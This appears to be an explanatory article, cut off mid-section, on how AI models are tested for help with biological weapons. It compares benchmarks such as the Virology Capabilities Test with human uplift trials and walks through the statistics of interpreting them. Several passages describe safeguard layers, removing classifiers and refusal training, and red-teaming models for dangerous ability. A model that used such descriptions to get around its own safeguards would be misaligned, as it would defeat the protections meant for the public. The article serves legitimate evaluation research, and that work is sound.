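# How test conditions differ between AI biology benchmarks and human uplift trials

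## How AI models are tested for help with biological weapons

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, can explain published research, draft laboratory procedures and suggest why an experiment failed. This help is useful in medicine, but it might also be useful to someone trying to make a biological weapon. AI companies, government institutes and independent researchers therefore test the most capable models for dangerous biological ability, often before release. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a broad review of the evidence on AI risks, models now match or exceed experts on many tests of knowledge relevant to such weapons, but it remains very uncertain how much this changes the danger.

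No one can test the danger directly, because a full test would mean trying to make a biological weapon. An attacker would have to obtain materials, build and test an agent, and release it. Information from a model is one small part of that process. Steph Guerra, who leads research on AI and biotechnology at the policy institute RAND, calls the available studies "snapshots" in RAND's *Biosecurity in the Age of AI* (2026). A study of how well AI helps people develop weapons could also breach national security law or the Biological Weapons Convention, so researchers often use similar but harmless tasks instead, such as culturing low-risk bacteria.

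### Benchmarks and uplift trials

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks that testers give to a model and score, with no human user involved. In *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, Ho and Berg (2025) reviewed the published biological-risk evaluations of eight AI companies and found that benchmarks made up around 40% of Anthropic's, 50% of OpenAI's and 80% of Google DeepMind's. Benchmarks are easy to repeat because a computer marks the answers and testers can reuse the same questions for each new model. Anyone can also compare different companies' scores.

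An uplift trial tests people using an AI model, rather than the model alone. Researchers give two groups the same work, one with the model and the internet and the other with only the internet, and compare the results. A person's result with the model is the assisted score, and the improvement caused by access to the model is the uplift. Researchers state uplift as a difference or a ratio. If the internet group averages 25% and the model group 50%, the uplift is 25 percentage points, or twofold. Ratios can mislead when the baseline is high. Ho and Berg noticed that Anthropic had set a fivefold uplift as its threshold for significant additional risk in a trial where the internet group's baseline was 25%. Meeting that threshold would require a score of 125%, which is impossible if the scale stopped at 100, but Anthropic had not published the scale's range.

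In one example of a human uplift trial, Anthropic gave participants up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. Some had only the internet, and others also had Claude. Each group had 8 to 10 people, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025). Outside graders marked the plans against a detailed rubric. Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) reports that participants with Claude Opus 4 scored much higher and made substantially fewer critical errors.

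All of this was done on paper. Other trials use in silico tasks, which people do entirely on a computer, such as analysing a genetic sequence. A few take place in a wet lab, where participants handle physical biological materials. Most of the public debate concerns novices, people with little or no experience of laboratory biology, though each study sets its own cut-off.

### What the results decide

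Developers run these tests to decide whether to release a model and which safeguards to release it with. In 2025 they usually released the model with added safeguards. Anthropic shipped Claude Opus 4 under stricter protections, called AI Safety Level 3, because it could no longer confidently rule out that the model would help people with a basic scientific education to develop biological weapons. OpenAI treated GPT-5-Thinking and ChatGPT Agent as "High capability" and applied the matching safeguards. Google DeepMind added mitigations to Gemini 2.5 Deep Think after the model triggered an early-warning alert for chemical and biological risk. Anthropic and OpenAI acted because their tests had not ruled out danger, though neither claimed definitive evidence of it. A test result can therefore lead to stricter safeguards without proving that anyone would gain from the model.

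Ho and Berg argue that a poor benchmark score is good evidence that a model adds little risk, but a high score is highly ambiguous because benchmark questions leave out much of what makes real work hard. A model could answer every question correctly and still add nothing to what a determined person can find with a search engine. A user might also fail to get an answer the model could give because they did not know what to ask.

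Uplift trials test whether a model's knowledge is of practical use. According to Anthropic, such a test must involve real people in something close to the feared situation, and it must compare the model with the most accessible alternative, the internet. These trials are slow, expensive and usually small, and models improve so fast that the findings soon apply only to outdated ones.

Perhaps for those reasons, few companies publish human uplift trials. In July 2025 the Future of Life Institute credited only one of seven developers, Anthropic, with such a trial. The count leaves out an OpenAI study of GPT-4 with 100 participants. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*, a review by Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares (2026), reports that the study found at most a mild and statistically insignificant benefit. Anthropic has since regularly run both automated tests and uplift trials.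 Its system card for Claude Opus 4.5, the technical document that accompanies a release, includes both for virology. The company also states its conclusions in terms of uplift. Before releasing Claude Sonnet 5 in June 2026, Anthropic judged, with some uncertainty, that the model's uplift to people who could not otherwise develop chemical or biological weapons was "limited".

Written plans don't show whether people can carry out the laboratory work. In 2024, Anthropic ran a pilot in which eight people attempted basic laboratory procedures, and it saw no evidence of uplift. But everyone did surprisingly well, including the people who had only the internet. The pilot had too few participants and its tasks were too easy to show much. Anthropic later co-sponsored a far larger laboratory trial through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body.

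### Elicitation, safeguards and three versions of a model

A model's score depends on elicitation, the work of drawing out its best performance through prompting, tools, repeated attempts and other methods. A tester who asks a question once may get a worse answer than one who lets the model search the literature, asks ten times and keeps the best reply. The difference can be large enough to change a safety finding. In cybersecurity, outside testers who added extra software around some models reportedly drew out greater abilities than the developers had measured before release. In biology, it is often hard to tell how much elicitation was done because, as Ho and Berg complain, developers' documents tend to omit which methods the testers used and whether they were enough. In an uplift trial, the participants do much of this work themselves.

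Safeguards reduce the help a model gives, and they come in two layers. The first is refusal training, in which the developer trains the model itself to decline certain requests. The second is classifiers, which are separate filters that read the model's inputs and outputs and block harmful material. Anthropic's classifiers run in real time and target a narrow class of dangerous information.

Testers can remove one layer or both, which gives three versions of a model. As a harmless example, suppose a developer forbids its model to help anyone bake sourdough bread, and someone asks why their loaf came out flat.

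A helpful-only model is one that the developer has trained to assist without refusing and keeps for testing. If a user asks why a sourdough loaf came out dense, the model might suggest a weak starter or too short a rise, and explain how to tell which was the cause.

A classifiers-off model is the released model with its external filters disabled. Its refusal training may still be intact, so the model might decline a question, answer vaguely, or answer in full because the training did not quite cover that wording. Testers can only find out which by asking the question.

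The safeguarded model is the version the public gets, with all its safeguards on. It will most likely refuse a request for help with a biological weapon, and if it does start to answer, a classifier can cut the answer off. An overcautious filter might also block a harmless biology question.

The three versions may contain the same information about bread, but a tester would still record three different results. A low score from the safeguarded model may reflect its safeguards rather than a lack of knowledge. A high score from the helpful-only model shows what the model can do, but not how much of that ability an ordinary user could access. Developers sometimes test two versions for this reason. The same reasoning applies outside biology. When Anthropic tested Claude Opus 5 in July 2026 for the ability to run an online influence campaign, the fully trained model refused, so that result alone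 could not show whether it had the ability. The helpful-only version attempted the task but fell well short of what an autonomous campaign needs.

Descriptions of trials often leave unclear whether the model was helpful-only or classifiers-off. Anthropic writes that participants in its planning trial used Claude "with safeguards removed" to gauge the technology's maximum capabilities, but that phrase alone could describe either version. Open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download and alter, complicate the distinction further. The developer may release such a model with refusal training in place, but users can remove it, which RAND's researchers found trivial and cheap.

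### The Virology Capabilities Test

The benchmark that matters most to this debate is the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT), which the biosecurity organisation SecureBio designed. Each question describes a laboratory procedure involving viruses and a problem that arose, often with an image, and asks what explains the problem or what to do about it. The question writers aimed for practical relevance and for answers that no one could look up online. Many questions require tacit knowledge, which people usually pick up by doing the work and seldom write down.

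Ho and Berg consider the VCT substantially more informative than the two other benchmarks that developers use most. One, LAB-Bench, includes a set of questions in which the model must spot errors that the question writers inserted into public laboratory protocols. A real attacker could open the correct protocol instead. The other, the biology and chemistry part of the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy benchmark, seems to them more like a science quiz.

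*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) describes a format in which each question comes with 4 to 10 statements, and the answer has to identify every correct one. A baking question in this format would show a photograph of a flat loaf, describe what the baker did, and list six possible explanations, of which perhaps three are true. Picking only two of the three, or all three plus a false one, would earn nothing. Someone who guessed at random on each statement would get a four-statement question right one time in 16 and a ten-statement question right one time in 1,024.

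Scores on the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT) look low by the standards of an ordinary exam. Expert virologists with internet access averaged 22.1% on questions within their own sub-areas. Chan and colleagues compare that average with the 43.8% scored by OpenAI's o3, the leading model in SecureBio's 2025 results. The model outperformed 94% of the expert virologists.

The 94% figure is o3's rank against individual experts, each working within a speciality, not its share of correct answers. o3 got more than half of the questions wrong. Zhang and colleagues report that experts had 15 to 30 minutes for each question and could use any resource except language models and colleagues. A virologist with a failed experiment would normally have more time and would ask a colleague. o3 therefore beat specialists at diagnosing written problems when they were working alone under a time limit. This is still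 a striking result for a general-purpose chatbot model, and later models have probably gone further. *Section 2*, a set of third-party notes on Anthropic's evaluations of Claude Mythos Preview, gives that model a VCT score of 0.574.

### Where the tests disagree

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the large laboratory trial that the Frontier Model Forum helped to fund. The trial, which had 153 novices, found no significant benefit from access to models: 5.2% of those with models completed the core sequence of tasks, against 6.6% of those with the internet alone. The VCT result alone would lead one to expect novices with models to do far better than those without. When Zhang and colleagues gave novices biology problems to solve on a computer, access to models raised their accuracy from about 5% to over 17%. Both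 trials used models from the same generation, including several of the same models. Divergence is the difference between the uplift that a benchmark score leads one to expect and the uplift that a trial observes, and it seems much wider in the laboratory than at the computer.

Chan and colleagues warn against directly comparing uplift estimates from such different studies. Some of the disagreement is surely due to the difference between laboratory work and work at a computer, but the tests also differ in which version of the model people used, who prompted it and how long they had. The models in Hong and colleagues' laboratory ran without safety classifiers, so the tests only partly fit the common picture of experts prompting an unrestricted model in the benchmarks while beginners struggle with a safeguarded one in the trials. Which of these differences explain the disagreement, and whose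 conditions are most like those of a person who means to do harm?

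## How to tell whether a difference in conditions widens or narrows the gap

A benchmark measures a model's level of performance, such as 44% of questions right, while an uplift trial measures the difference in performance between two groups of people, so we can't meaningfully subtract one from the other. To compare them, we first have to estimate how much uplift the benchmark score would lead us to expect.

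### Three scores

The model-alone score, M(v, p), depends on the model version v (helpful-only, classifiers-off or safeguarded) and on how the tester prompts it, p. The assisted score, A(v, s, t), depends on the version, the user's skill s at getting help from a model, and the time t the user has. The internet-only score, C(t), depends on time but not on version or prompting skill, because people in that group have no model. Uplift is either the difference A − C or the ratio A ÷ C.

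*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026), a proposed set of standards for uplift trials, notes that OpenAI has used "uplift" differently, to mean changes in performance from one model version to another. In this notation, that is one M minus another, with no human user involved.

The simplest prediction from a benchmark is that people with the model will do as well as the model does alone. The expected uplift is then M − C and the observed uplift is A − C, so the divergence is:

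(M − C) − (A − C) = M − A

On a task that both a model and a person can attempt, the internet-only score cancels out, so the divergence is the score of the model working alone minus the score of a person using the model.

In a trial by Zhang and colleagues, novices taking a multiple-choice test about working with human pathogens averaged 0.104 with the internet and 0.413 with models, while the models alone averaged 0.411. The expected uplift was 0.307 and the observed uplift was 0.309, a divergence of only 0.002. On a molecular biology test in the same trial, models alone scored 0.492 and novices using them scored 0.253, a divergence of 0.239.

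The prediction that A will equal M is crude. A researcher who worked on the laboratory trial explains in a post for METR, an organisation that tests AI capabilities, that such a trial measures the model's maximum capability combined with the participants' ability to use it. A can fall below M if participants ask poor questions or ignore good answers, and can rise above M if they catch the model's mistakes.

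A wet-lab trial has no M, because a chatbot can't do lab work by itself, so the expected uplift has to come from another source. Hong and colleagues could compare their laboratory trial's result with a companion survey of subject-matter experts and superforecasters, people with a strong record of accurate predictions. The forecasters expected 12.0% of the internet group and 27.0% of the model group to complete the core sequence of tasks, an uplift of 15 percentage points. The observed uplift was −1.4 points, so the divergence was 16.4 points. The forecasters presumably considered more than benchmark scores, so their 15 points is an informed guess rather than the uplift implied by the Virology Capabilities Test alone.

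C doesn't cancel here, because the forecasters also got the internet group wrong. That group finished 5.4 points below its forecast, and the model group finished 21.8 points below its own. The difference between these two errors is the 16.4-point divergence.

### The sign rule

A condition widens the gap if it favours the benchmark, by raising M or lowering A, and narrows it if it favours the trial, by lowering M or raising A. If the expected uplift comes from a forecast, a C higher than the forecasters assumed also widens the gap, because it leaves less uplift to observe.

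| Condition | Usual effect on the scores | Effect on the divergence |
|---|---|---|
| Testers keep the model's best answer out of several | Raises M | Widens |
| Testers ask each question once, with a bare prompt | Lowers M | Narrows |
| Testers mark refusals as wrong answers | Lowers M | Narrows |
| Trial participants use a safeguarded model | Lowers A | Widens |
| Trial participants get training in prompting | Raises A | Narrows |
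| The internet group secretly uses AI | Raises C | Widens, if the forecast assumed no AI use |

Contrary to the common picture, not all the generous conditions are on the benchmark side, so matching the conditions could widen the gap as well as shrink it. Two rows in the table describe practices that lower M but are ordinary in benchmarks. Zhang and colleagues tested models on their fixed question sets with "zero-shot" prompts, which contain no worked examples. On a separate long virology task, they scored refusals as zero.

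Correcting either practice would probably widen the gap. In an invented example, a model refuses 20 of 100 questions and gets 50 of the other 80 right. It scores 0.50 if refusals are marked as wrong and 0.625 if they are excluded. If novices using the model score 0.30, excluding refusals widens the gap from 0.20 to 0.325. Neither of the model's scores is exactly what a helpful-only model would get, since the refused questions may have been harder or easier than the rest. The same reasoning casts doubt on the near-zero gap in the human pathogen test, where better prompting might have raised the models' scores above the novices'.

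Readers can make such corrections only if developers publish the test conditions. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) propose a reporting standard for chemical and biological benchmarks in *STREAM (ChemBio)*. It calls for developers to state which version of the model they tested, which safeguards were active, how they prompted the model and, where it matters, how many questions it refused.

The table gives usual effects, but some conditions can have the opposite effect. For example, removing safeguards can lower a score instead of raising it. McCaslin and colleagues point to two chemical and biological tests in which OpenAI's o1 scored higher with its safeguards than without them. They suggest that the extra training that makes a model helpful-only may also make it less able.

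When the expected uplift comes from a forecast, more time could also raise or lower the uplift, because it affects both groups in a trial. Extra hours might let people with a model ask better follow-up questions, which would raise A and increase the uplift. They might equally let the internet group find the same answers more slowly, which would raise C and reduce the uplift. A trial with a single deadline can't show which would happen.

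### How much of the gap comes from each condition

We can know the direction of an effect without knowing its size. Suppose researchers set one task with a fixed time limit and vary only the model version and the users' skill. The four assisted scores below are invented.

| | Skilled users | Unskilled users |
|---|---|---|
| Helpful-only model | 0.70 | 0.40 |
| Safeguarded model | 0.50 | 0.10 |

Unskilled users with the safeguarded model score 0.60 lower than skilled users with the helpful-only model. Because the two groups differ in both skill and safeguards, this comparison alone can't show how much of the drop is due to the safeguards.

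One way to find out how much each condition contributes to the gap is to start at 0.70 and switch the safeguards on first. The score falls to 0.50, so the safeguards account for 0.20. Replacing the skilled users with unskilled ones then lowers the score to 0.10, so skill accounts for the other 0.40.

But if the users change first, the score falls from 0.70 to 0.40, so skill accounts for 0.30. Switching the safeguards on then lowers the score to 0.10, so they also account for 0.30.

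Both calculations are correct. They disagree because the safeguards lowered unskilled users' scores by 0.30 and skilled users' scores by only 0.20. Statisticians call this an interaction, where the effect of one condition depends on the setting of another. The interaction here is 0.10, the difference between the two reductions. This could happen if unskilled users gave up after a refusal while skilled users made better use of partial answers. If unskilled users with the safeguarded model had scored 0.20 instead of 0.10, the safeguards would have lowered both groups' scores by 0.20 and the order would not have mattered.

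It is better to report the loss from safeguards separately for unskilled users (0.30) and skilled users (0.20), since the relevant figure depends on which group the reader is concerned about. Averaging the two orders attributes 0.25 to safeguards and 0.35 to skill. These figures add up to 0.60, but 0.25 is the wrong loss for both kinds of user.

### Crossed designs

To measure an interaction, researchers need a crossed design, in which they vary each condition separately and test every combination. A researcher who had only three of the four scores in the example (0.70, 0.50 and 0.40) would naturally subtract both losses from 0.70, predict 0.20 for the last combination and miss the interaction. Measuring an interaction from a published benchmark and a published trial is harder still, because together they cover only two combinations and usually use different tasks.

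Changing conditions one after another has the same weakness. In a made-up results table that McCaslin and colleagues use to illustrate good reporting, a model scores 47.3% under standard conditions, 52.6% with extra software around it, and 63.7% when the testers also give it more computing resources and keep the best of five answers. A reader can see that elicitation matters, but can't tell how much of the final 11.1-point gain came from the computing resources and how much from keeping the best answer, because both changed at once.

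Crossed designs need many participants in human trials. Two versions, two levels of skill and two time limits make eight combinations, and each time limit also needs its own internet-only group. *Principles and Guidelines* advises that testing for an interaction takes about four times as many participants as testing for a main effect, the average effect of one condition. With N participants in two equal groups, the variance of the difference between the group averages is 4σ²/N, where σ² is the variance of individual results. An interaction is a difference between two differences, and each of the four groups has only N/4 people, so the variance of the estimated interaction is 16σ²/N.

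Detecting an interaction as large as the average effect takes four times as many participants, but interactions can be much smaller. In the invented example, the average effect of safeguards is 0.25 and the interaction is 0.10. Because the interaction is 2.5 times smaller, the factor of four must be multiplied by 6.25, so a trial would need 25 times as many participants to measure the interaction as reliably as the average effect. This assumes that results vary by the same amount in every group.

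No published biology trial comes close to that. Hong and colleagues checked whether the benefit of models for cell culture, one of their laboratory tasks, depended on participants' previous experience with language models. They found no clear evidence that it did (P = 0.12), but with 153 participants, the check could easily have missed a real interaction. The trial also didn't randomly assign experience, so participants with more of it may have differed in other ways.

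*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) argues against pursuing statistical power. After piloting a laboratory protocol on volunteers, the paper concludes that formal hypothesis testing does not make sense for uplift studies. It favors a rich description of how AI changes what people do, because regulators and designers are not currently waiting for a yes-or-no answer. This is a reasonable use of a small study, since watching a participant give up after a refusal might reveal more about safeguards than an inconclusive P value. But description cannot show how much of the 0.60 is due to safeguards and how much to skill, which we need to know to explain why benchmarks and trials disagree.

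Researchers can answer part of this question more cheaply. Without recruiting anyone, they can run the same benchmark questions on two versions of the model, each with two kinds of prompt. This would show whether better prompting recovers some of the performance lost to safeguards, though only for the model alone. On short tasks, researchers can also test the same people in more than one condition. Zhang and colleagues had ten of their participants alternate between using models and using only the internet. Comparing each person with themselves removes much of the variation between people. This method suits separate quiz questions better than eight weeks of laboratory work, where participants would carry anything they learned from a model in the first month into the second.

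### Risk ratios, odds ratios and high control scores

The size of an uplift also depends on how researchers express it. A risk ratio is one group's success rate divided by the other's. An odds ratio is one group's odds of success divided by the other's, where the odds are successes divided by failures. If 80% of one group and 50% of the other succeed, the risk ratio is 1.6, but the odds ratio is 4, because the first group has four successes for every failure and the second has one.

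The two ratios are nearly the same when few people succeed, and they differ more as success becomes more common. In the table, the odds ratio is always 4 and only the internet-only score changes.

| Internet-only score | Assisted score | Difference | Risk ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 17% | 12 points | 3.5 |
| 50% | 80% | 30 points | 1.6 |
| 90% | 97% | 7 points | 1.1 |

Reading an odds ratio as a risk ratio can make an uplift look larger than it was. Zhang and colleagues' headline result is that novices with models were "4.16× more accurate" than those without, but the interval they give with this figure is for an odds ratio. Their accuracies, about 5% without models and just over 17% with them, imply a risk ratio of around 3.4, which is still a large uplift. The two ratios differ more in Hong and colleagues' cell culture task, where success was common. The success rates were 68.8% with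 models and 55.3% without, which gives a risk ratio of 1.25 but an odds ratio of about 1.8.

Cell culture also shows how a high control score limits measured uplift. Because 55.3% of the internet group succeeded, the ratio would have been only 1.8 even if everyone in the model group had succeeded. The observed ratio was 1.25, and a doubling was impossible. The same kind of ceiling may have put Anthropic's fivefold threshold out of reach. Hong and colleagues had expected cell culture to be hard for novices because it relies on skills that people usually learn from a mentor, but the internet group did far better than expected.

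Researchers can accidentally raise the control score by giving participants help. In the long virology task, Zhang and colleagues gave every participant the key scientific paper. The internet group scored 0.582 and the model group 0.534. This was the only one of the eight benchmarks on which models brought no improvement. The researchers think providing the paper changed the task from finding the right literature to reading it, which "likely compresses" the possible uplift. A higher internet-only score doesn't widen the divergence here, because models can attempt this task alone and the divergence is M − A. The study also accidentally left out a required part of the instructions to participants, so the paper may not fully explain the missing uplift.

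Very hard tasks cause the opposite problem. If almost everyone fails, a real benefit may produce too few successes to detect. In the laboratory trial, only nine of the 153 participants completed the core sequence. Hong and colleagues calculate that if models had doubled the odds of success, their trial would have had only about a 36% chance of detecting it. *Principles and Guidelines* recommends piloting a trial to check for both problems, and reporting each effect in its original units alongside a standardised measure such as an odds ratio.

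With so few successes, the choice of measure even affects whether the trial contradicts the forecasters. They had expected a risk ratio of 2.25 (27.0% divided by 12.0%) and a difference of 15 percentage points. The observed ratio was 0.79, but its 95% confidence interval, the range of values reasonably compatible with the data, runs from 0.24 to 2.62, which includes the forecast. For the difference, a standard calculation from the trial's counts gives an upper limit of about 7 points. The trial is good evidence against an uplift of 15 points, but it can't rule out that models more than doubled a very small chance of success.

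## The conditions actually used in benchmarks and trials

Model safeguards and user skill vary among both benchmarks and trials. Each of the conditions commonly assumed is present in only some tests: an unrestricted model and expert prompting in benchmarks, and a safeguarded model and unskilled users in trials.

The trials in the table below date from 2024 to 2026. In 2024, Mouton, Lucas and Guest of RAND, in *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks*, had people plan a hypothetical attack using the same safeguarded models that were available to the public. OpenAI gave participants in its GPT-4 study a research version with fewer restrictions. Neither trial found a statistically significant benefit. Anthropic's planning trial with Claude Opus 4 followed in 2025, as did a small laboratory pilot at Los Alamos National Laboratory in the United States, described in *Measuring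 skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*. The 2026 trials are one by Zhang and colleagues, one by Hong and colleagues, and one reported in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, a model the company offered only to selected partners. The card also includes benchmark scores.

| Test | Model version | Prompting or training | Time | Users | Task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
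| Virology Capabilities Test, Zhang and colleagues' runs | Public models | Zero-shot prompts | Not relevant | None | Questions with several correct answers |
| Virology Capabilities Test, Anthropic's runs | Best of several versions, including helpful-only | Refined prompts and tools | Not relevant | None | Questions with several correct answers |
| Long virology task, Zhang and colleagues' runs | Models that could refuse | Ten runs on each of four models | Not relevant | None | Multi-step problem at a computer |
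| RAND trial, 2024 | Safeguarded | — | — | Experts, students and novices | Written attack plan |
| OpenAI trial, 2024 | Research version with fewer restrictions | — | — | 50 experts and 50 students | Written answers |
| Anthropic trial, 2025 | "Safeguards removed" | — | Up to two days | Novices | Written acquisition plan |
| Los Alamos pilot, 2025 | ChatGPT o1 | Expert help when stuck | About three days | 10 staff new to laboratory work | Making bacteria produce a protein |
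| Anthropic trial, 2026 | Helpful-only | Search and research tools | 16 hours | Biologists with PhD-level training | Written laboratory protocol |
| Zhang and colleagues, 2026 | Safeguarded | Some users had prompting experience | 1.5 to 13 hours a task | 57 novices | Eight computer-based benchmarks |
| Hong and colleagues, 2026 | Classifiers off | Four-hour course | 39 four-hour sessions | 153 novices | Five laboratory tasks |

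### Benchmark conditions

Anthropic's tests come closest to what people usually imagine a benchmark to be. Anthropic ran its automated biology tests on a helpful-only version of Claude Mythos Preview and on several snapshots of the model saved at different points in training, and reported the highest score on each test. Staff studied the model's failures and rewrote the prompts to address them. They also gave the model tools and, in most tests, let it reason at length before answering.

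Claude Mythos Preview's score of 0.574 on the Virology Capabilities Test is therefore an estimate of the most the model can do. This suits Anthropic's purpose, because a company should know a model's full ability when deciding how much protection it needs. But the highest of several scores is partly due to luck. If three equally able versions score 0.55, 0.56 and 0.57 by chance, reporting 0.57 slightly overstates the model's ability.

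Zhang and colleagues put much less work into the same benchmark, using zero-shot prompts and the standard multiple-choice routine in Inspect, the UK AI Security Institute's testing software. On the long virology task, they averaged ten runs of each of four models and counted refusals as zero. The models refused some requests, so they can't have been helpful-only versions. The models also had to find the relevant literature themselves, which the human participants did not, so their conditions were harsher.

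"Expert prompting" is thus a poor description of a zero-shot benchmark, but as Hong and colleagues point out, experts do write the questions, and they use technical language. Someone whose sourdough has failed might type "why is my bread bad?" A benchmark question would state the temperature, the rising time and the age of the starter, and include a photograph. Much of the diagnosis is knowing which of those details to mention. A benchmark gives them all to the model, but a novice in a trial has to notice them first.

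In red teaming, experts prompt an unrestricted model to probe it for dangerous abilities. Anthropic had more than a dozen experts work with Claude Mythos Preview and rate its help from 0 (nothing beyond a textbook or simple web search) to 4 (rare insights comparable to a world-leading expert's). The median rating was 2, meaning the model gave specific information and saved an expert meaningful time. Two biology experts gave it a 3 and nobody gave it a 4. Red teaming has no internet-only group, so these ratings are experts' opinions of uplift rather than measurements of it.

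Most benchmarks also set no time limit comparable to a person's. One exception is a test that Anthropic ran with Dyno Therapeutics, a company that uses AI to engineer gene therapies. Claude Mythos Preview was given a small set of measurements and had to predict how well RNA sequences would work, then design better ones. It had two hours of tool use, and the 57 people who had previously taken the test were told to spend no more than two to three hours. Under these fairly equal conditions, the model's average result was in the top quarter of the human results for both prediction and design.

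### Eight weeks in a laboratory

Hong and colleagues ran their trial in Cambridge, Massachusetts, from 26 June to 22 August 2025. They accepted only people with no more than two weeks of hands-on experience in the main laboratory techniques. Most participants were undergraduates, and half came from biological fields. The trial's "novices" were therefore beginners in laboratory work, but not necessarily in biology.

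All 153 participants took a four-hour course on using language models before they knew which group they would join. It covered prompting, uploading images and documents, and dealing with made-up answers, but used no examples from the study. An independent statistician then randomly assigned 77 people to the model group and 76 to the internet group. The model group had therefore probably had more instruction in prompting than most people have when they first open a chatbot.

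The model group could use any model from Anthropic, Google DeepMind or OpenAI, and could consult several at once. GPT-5 became available to them on 7 August and Claude Opus 4.1 on 18 August, so they used earlier models for most of the trial. The classifiers were off, but the models may still have had refusal training, since Hong and colleagues don't describe them as helpful-only. Any refusal training probably made little difference, because the tasks were harmless.

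Participants could attend 39 four-hour sessions (156 hours in total) and attended 37 on average. They worked alone and could not study the tasks at home. For each task, they received a goal but no instructions and had to choose materials from an inventory that included irrelevant ones. They could try each task as often as they liked.

The five tasks were measuring small volumes of liquid, growing human cells, assembling DNA, producing a harmless virus and measuring RNA. Together they represent the work of building a virus from a known genetic sequence. The core series of steps is growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Staff assessed the samples without knowing which group had produced them, to prevent bias.

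Four people in the model group (5.2%) and five in the internet group (6.6%) completed the core sequence. AI use in the internet group can't explain this result, because only four of its 76 members reported using AI tools, and excluding them did not change any conclusion.

The other results were more favorable to the models. The model group had a higher success rate on four of the five tasks, although none of the differences on the four main tasks was statistically significant in the full sample. It also succeeded at cell culture about six days sooner. Among the 128 people who attended at least 35 sessions, 79.7% of the model group succeeded at cell culture, against 62.5% of the internet group, a significant difference (P = 0.025). However, participants chose whether to keep attending, so the regular attenders in the two groups may have differed in more than their access to models.

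Because so few people finished, the researchers divided the four main tasks into 22 steps and counted how many people completed each one. The model group had a higher completion rate on 21 of the steps but a lower one on the final step of DNA assembly, which matters because the core sequence depends on that step.

Hong and colleagues also analyzed all five tasks together, allowing for differences in difficulty between tasks and in ability between people. They estimated that access to models multiplies the success rate on a typical task of this kind by 1.42, with a 95% credible interval of 0.74 to 2.62. Under the analysis's assumptions, the true value has a 95% probability of lying in that interval, and the probability of any benefit is 85.5%. The result suggests a modest benefit but is also compatible with no benefit. The researchers turned to this analysis after seeing how few people had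 finished, so it is weaker evidence than the main comparison they had registered in advance.

The estimate of 1.42 is compatible with the main result because it concerns success on one typical task, whereas the main result concerns finishing three particular tasks. For the core sequence, the same analysis estimates a ratio of 1.32, with an interval of 0.69 to 2.35.

Participants' conversations with the models suggest why the benefit was uneven. The models gave useful step-by-step instructions for cell culture, but for DNA assembly they had to analyse sequences and recommend specific components, and they often got both wrong. The model group asked for its first materials sooner than the internet group but was no more likely to ask for the right ones. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource. Hong and colleagues suggest that people may learn skills such as keeping a culture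 sterile more easily from a demonstration than from text.

### Eight benchmarks at a computer

Zhang and colleagues recruited two groups of biology novices. Ten people, mostly with backgrounds in subjects such as English, psychology and film, worked through questions from six benchmarks over two months. They alternated between having models and having only the internet. The other 47 had backgrounds in science, technology, engineering or mathematics and could program in Python. Each typically did one long coding task, either with or without models. Some people in both groups had already tested language models or practised writing prompts.

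Participants in the model condition could choose from public models, including o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with their safeguards in place. They could also request one report an hour from Gemini Deep Research, which searches the web and writes a report. Claude Opus 4 became available halfway through the study, but only 11% of participants used it.

Access to models raised accuracy about 3.4-fold, from about 5% to just over 17%. The paper's "4.16 times" is an odds ratio, with an interval from 2.63 to 6.87. Starting from 5% accuracy, that interval corresponds to an increase in accuracy of about 2.4-fold to 5.3-fold. Even the low end is a larger benefit than Hong and colleagues' best estimate for a typical laboratory task.

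The Virology Capabilities Test gives the clearest comparison, because it has results for experts too. Novices with only the internet averaged 0.051, novices with models averaged 0.277 and experts averaged 0.222. The novices had up to an hour and a half for each question, at least three times as long as the experts, who had 15 to 30 minutes. Time alone can't explain why the novices with models outscored the experts, since the internet-only novices had the same hour and a half and got almost everything wrong. But extra time may help people more when they have a model to question, and it is unknown how the experts would have scored with an hour and a half.

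Novices with models did not outscore experts on every test. On the molecular biology test, experts averaged 0.325 and novices with models averaged 0.253. The largest gain from using models was on one of the coding tasks, where the average score was 0.778 with models and 0.167 without them.

The study had 57 participants, but only ten of them supplied all the answers on the six shorter benchmarks, and usually only two attempted any one question. The results may therefore not represent novices in general. Participants also knew when they had access to a model, which may have affected how hard they tried.

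### The Los Alamos pilot

*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* describes a pilot at Los Alamos with only ten participants, all employees with no laboratory experience. Their harmless three-day task was to make bacteria produce proinsulin, the protein from which the body makes insulin. Five people had ChatGPT o1 and the internet, and five had only the internet.

On their first attempt, three of the five people with ChatGPT finished the task, compared with one of the five without it. If ChatGPT made no difference, a gap at least that large in its favour would occur by chance about one time in four. Everyone who failed could try again, and one more person in each group then succeeded, bringing the totals to four out of five with ChatGPT and two out of five without. The paper gives the total without ChatGPT as three out of five, which doesn't match its own counts.

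In both groups, an expert helped participants who got stuck, and for the ChatGPT group this could include help writing another prompt. The researchers warn that this help may have made the task look easier than it was. In the notation of the previous section, it probably raised both A and C, so it could have increased or decreased the measured uplift. Although the participants were unskilled, the help also means that the ChatGPT group's prompting was not entirely unskilled.

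The choice of ChatGPT version could also have changed the pilot's result, even with the same safeguards. The researchers first let volunteers use a version that worked with video and sound, expecting beginners to prefer it to text. The volunteers found it distracting, and its instructions repeatedly included pressing a red button on equipment that had no red button. The text-based o1 seemed to solve this problem, but its answers were often so long that reading them slowed people down.

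### An unrestricted model with trained biologists

The participants in Anthropic's 2026 trial were biologists with PhD-level training, though not in weapons or biodefence, and twelve of them used a helpful-only version of Claude Mythos Preview. They had 16 hours over three days to write a complete laboratory protocol for recovering a virus from synthetic DNA. Graders looked for 18 critical failures, any one of which would make the procedure fail.

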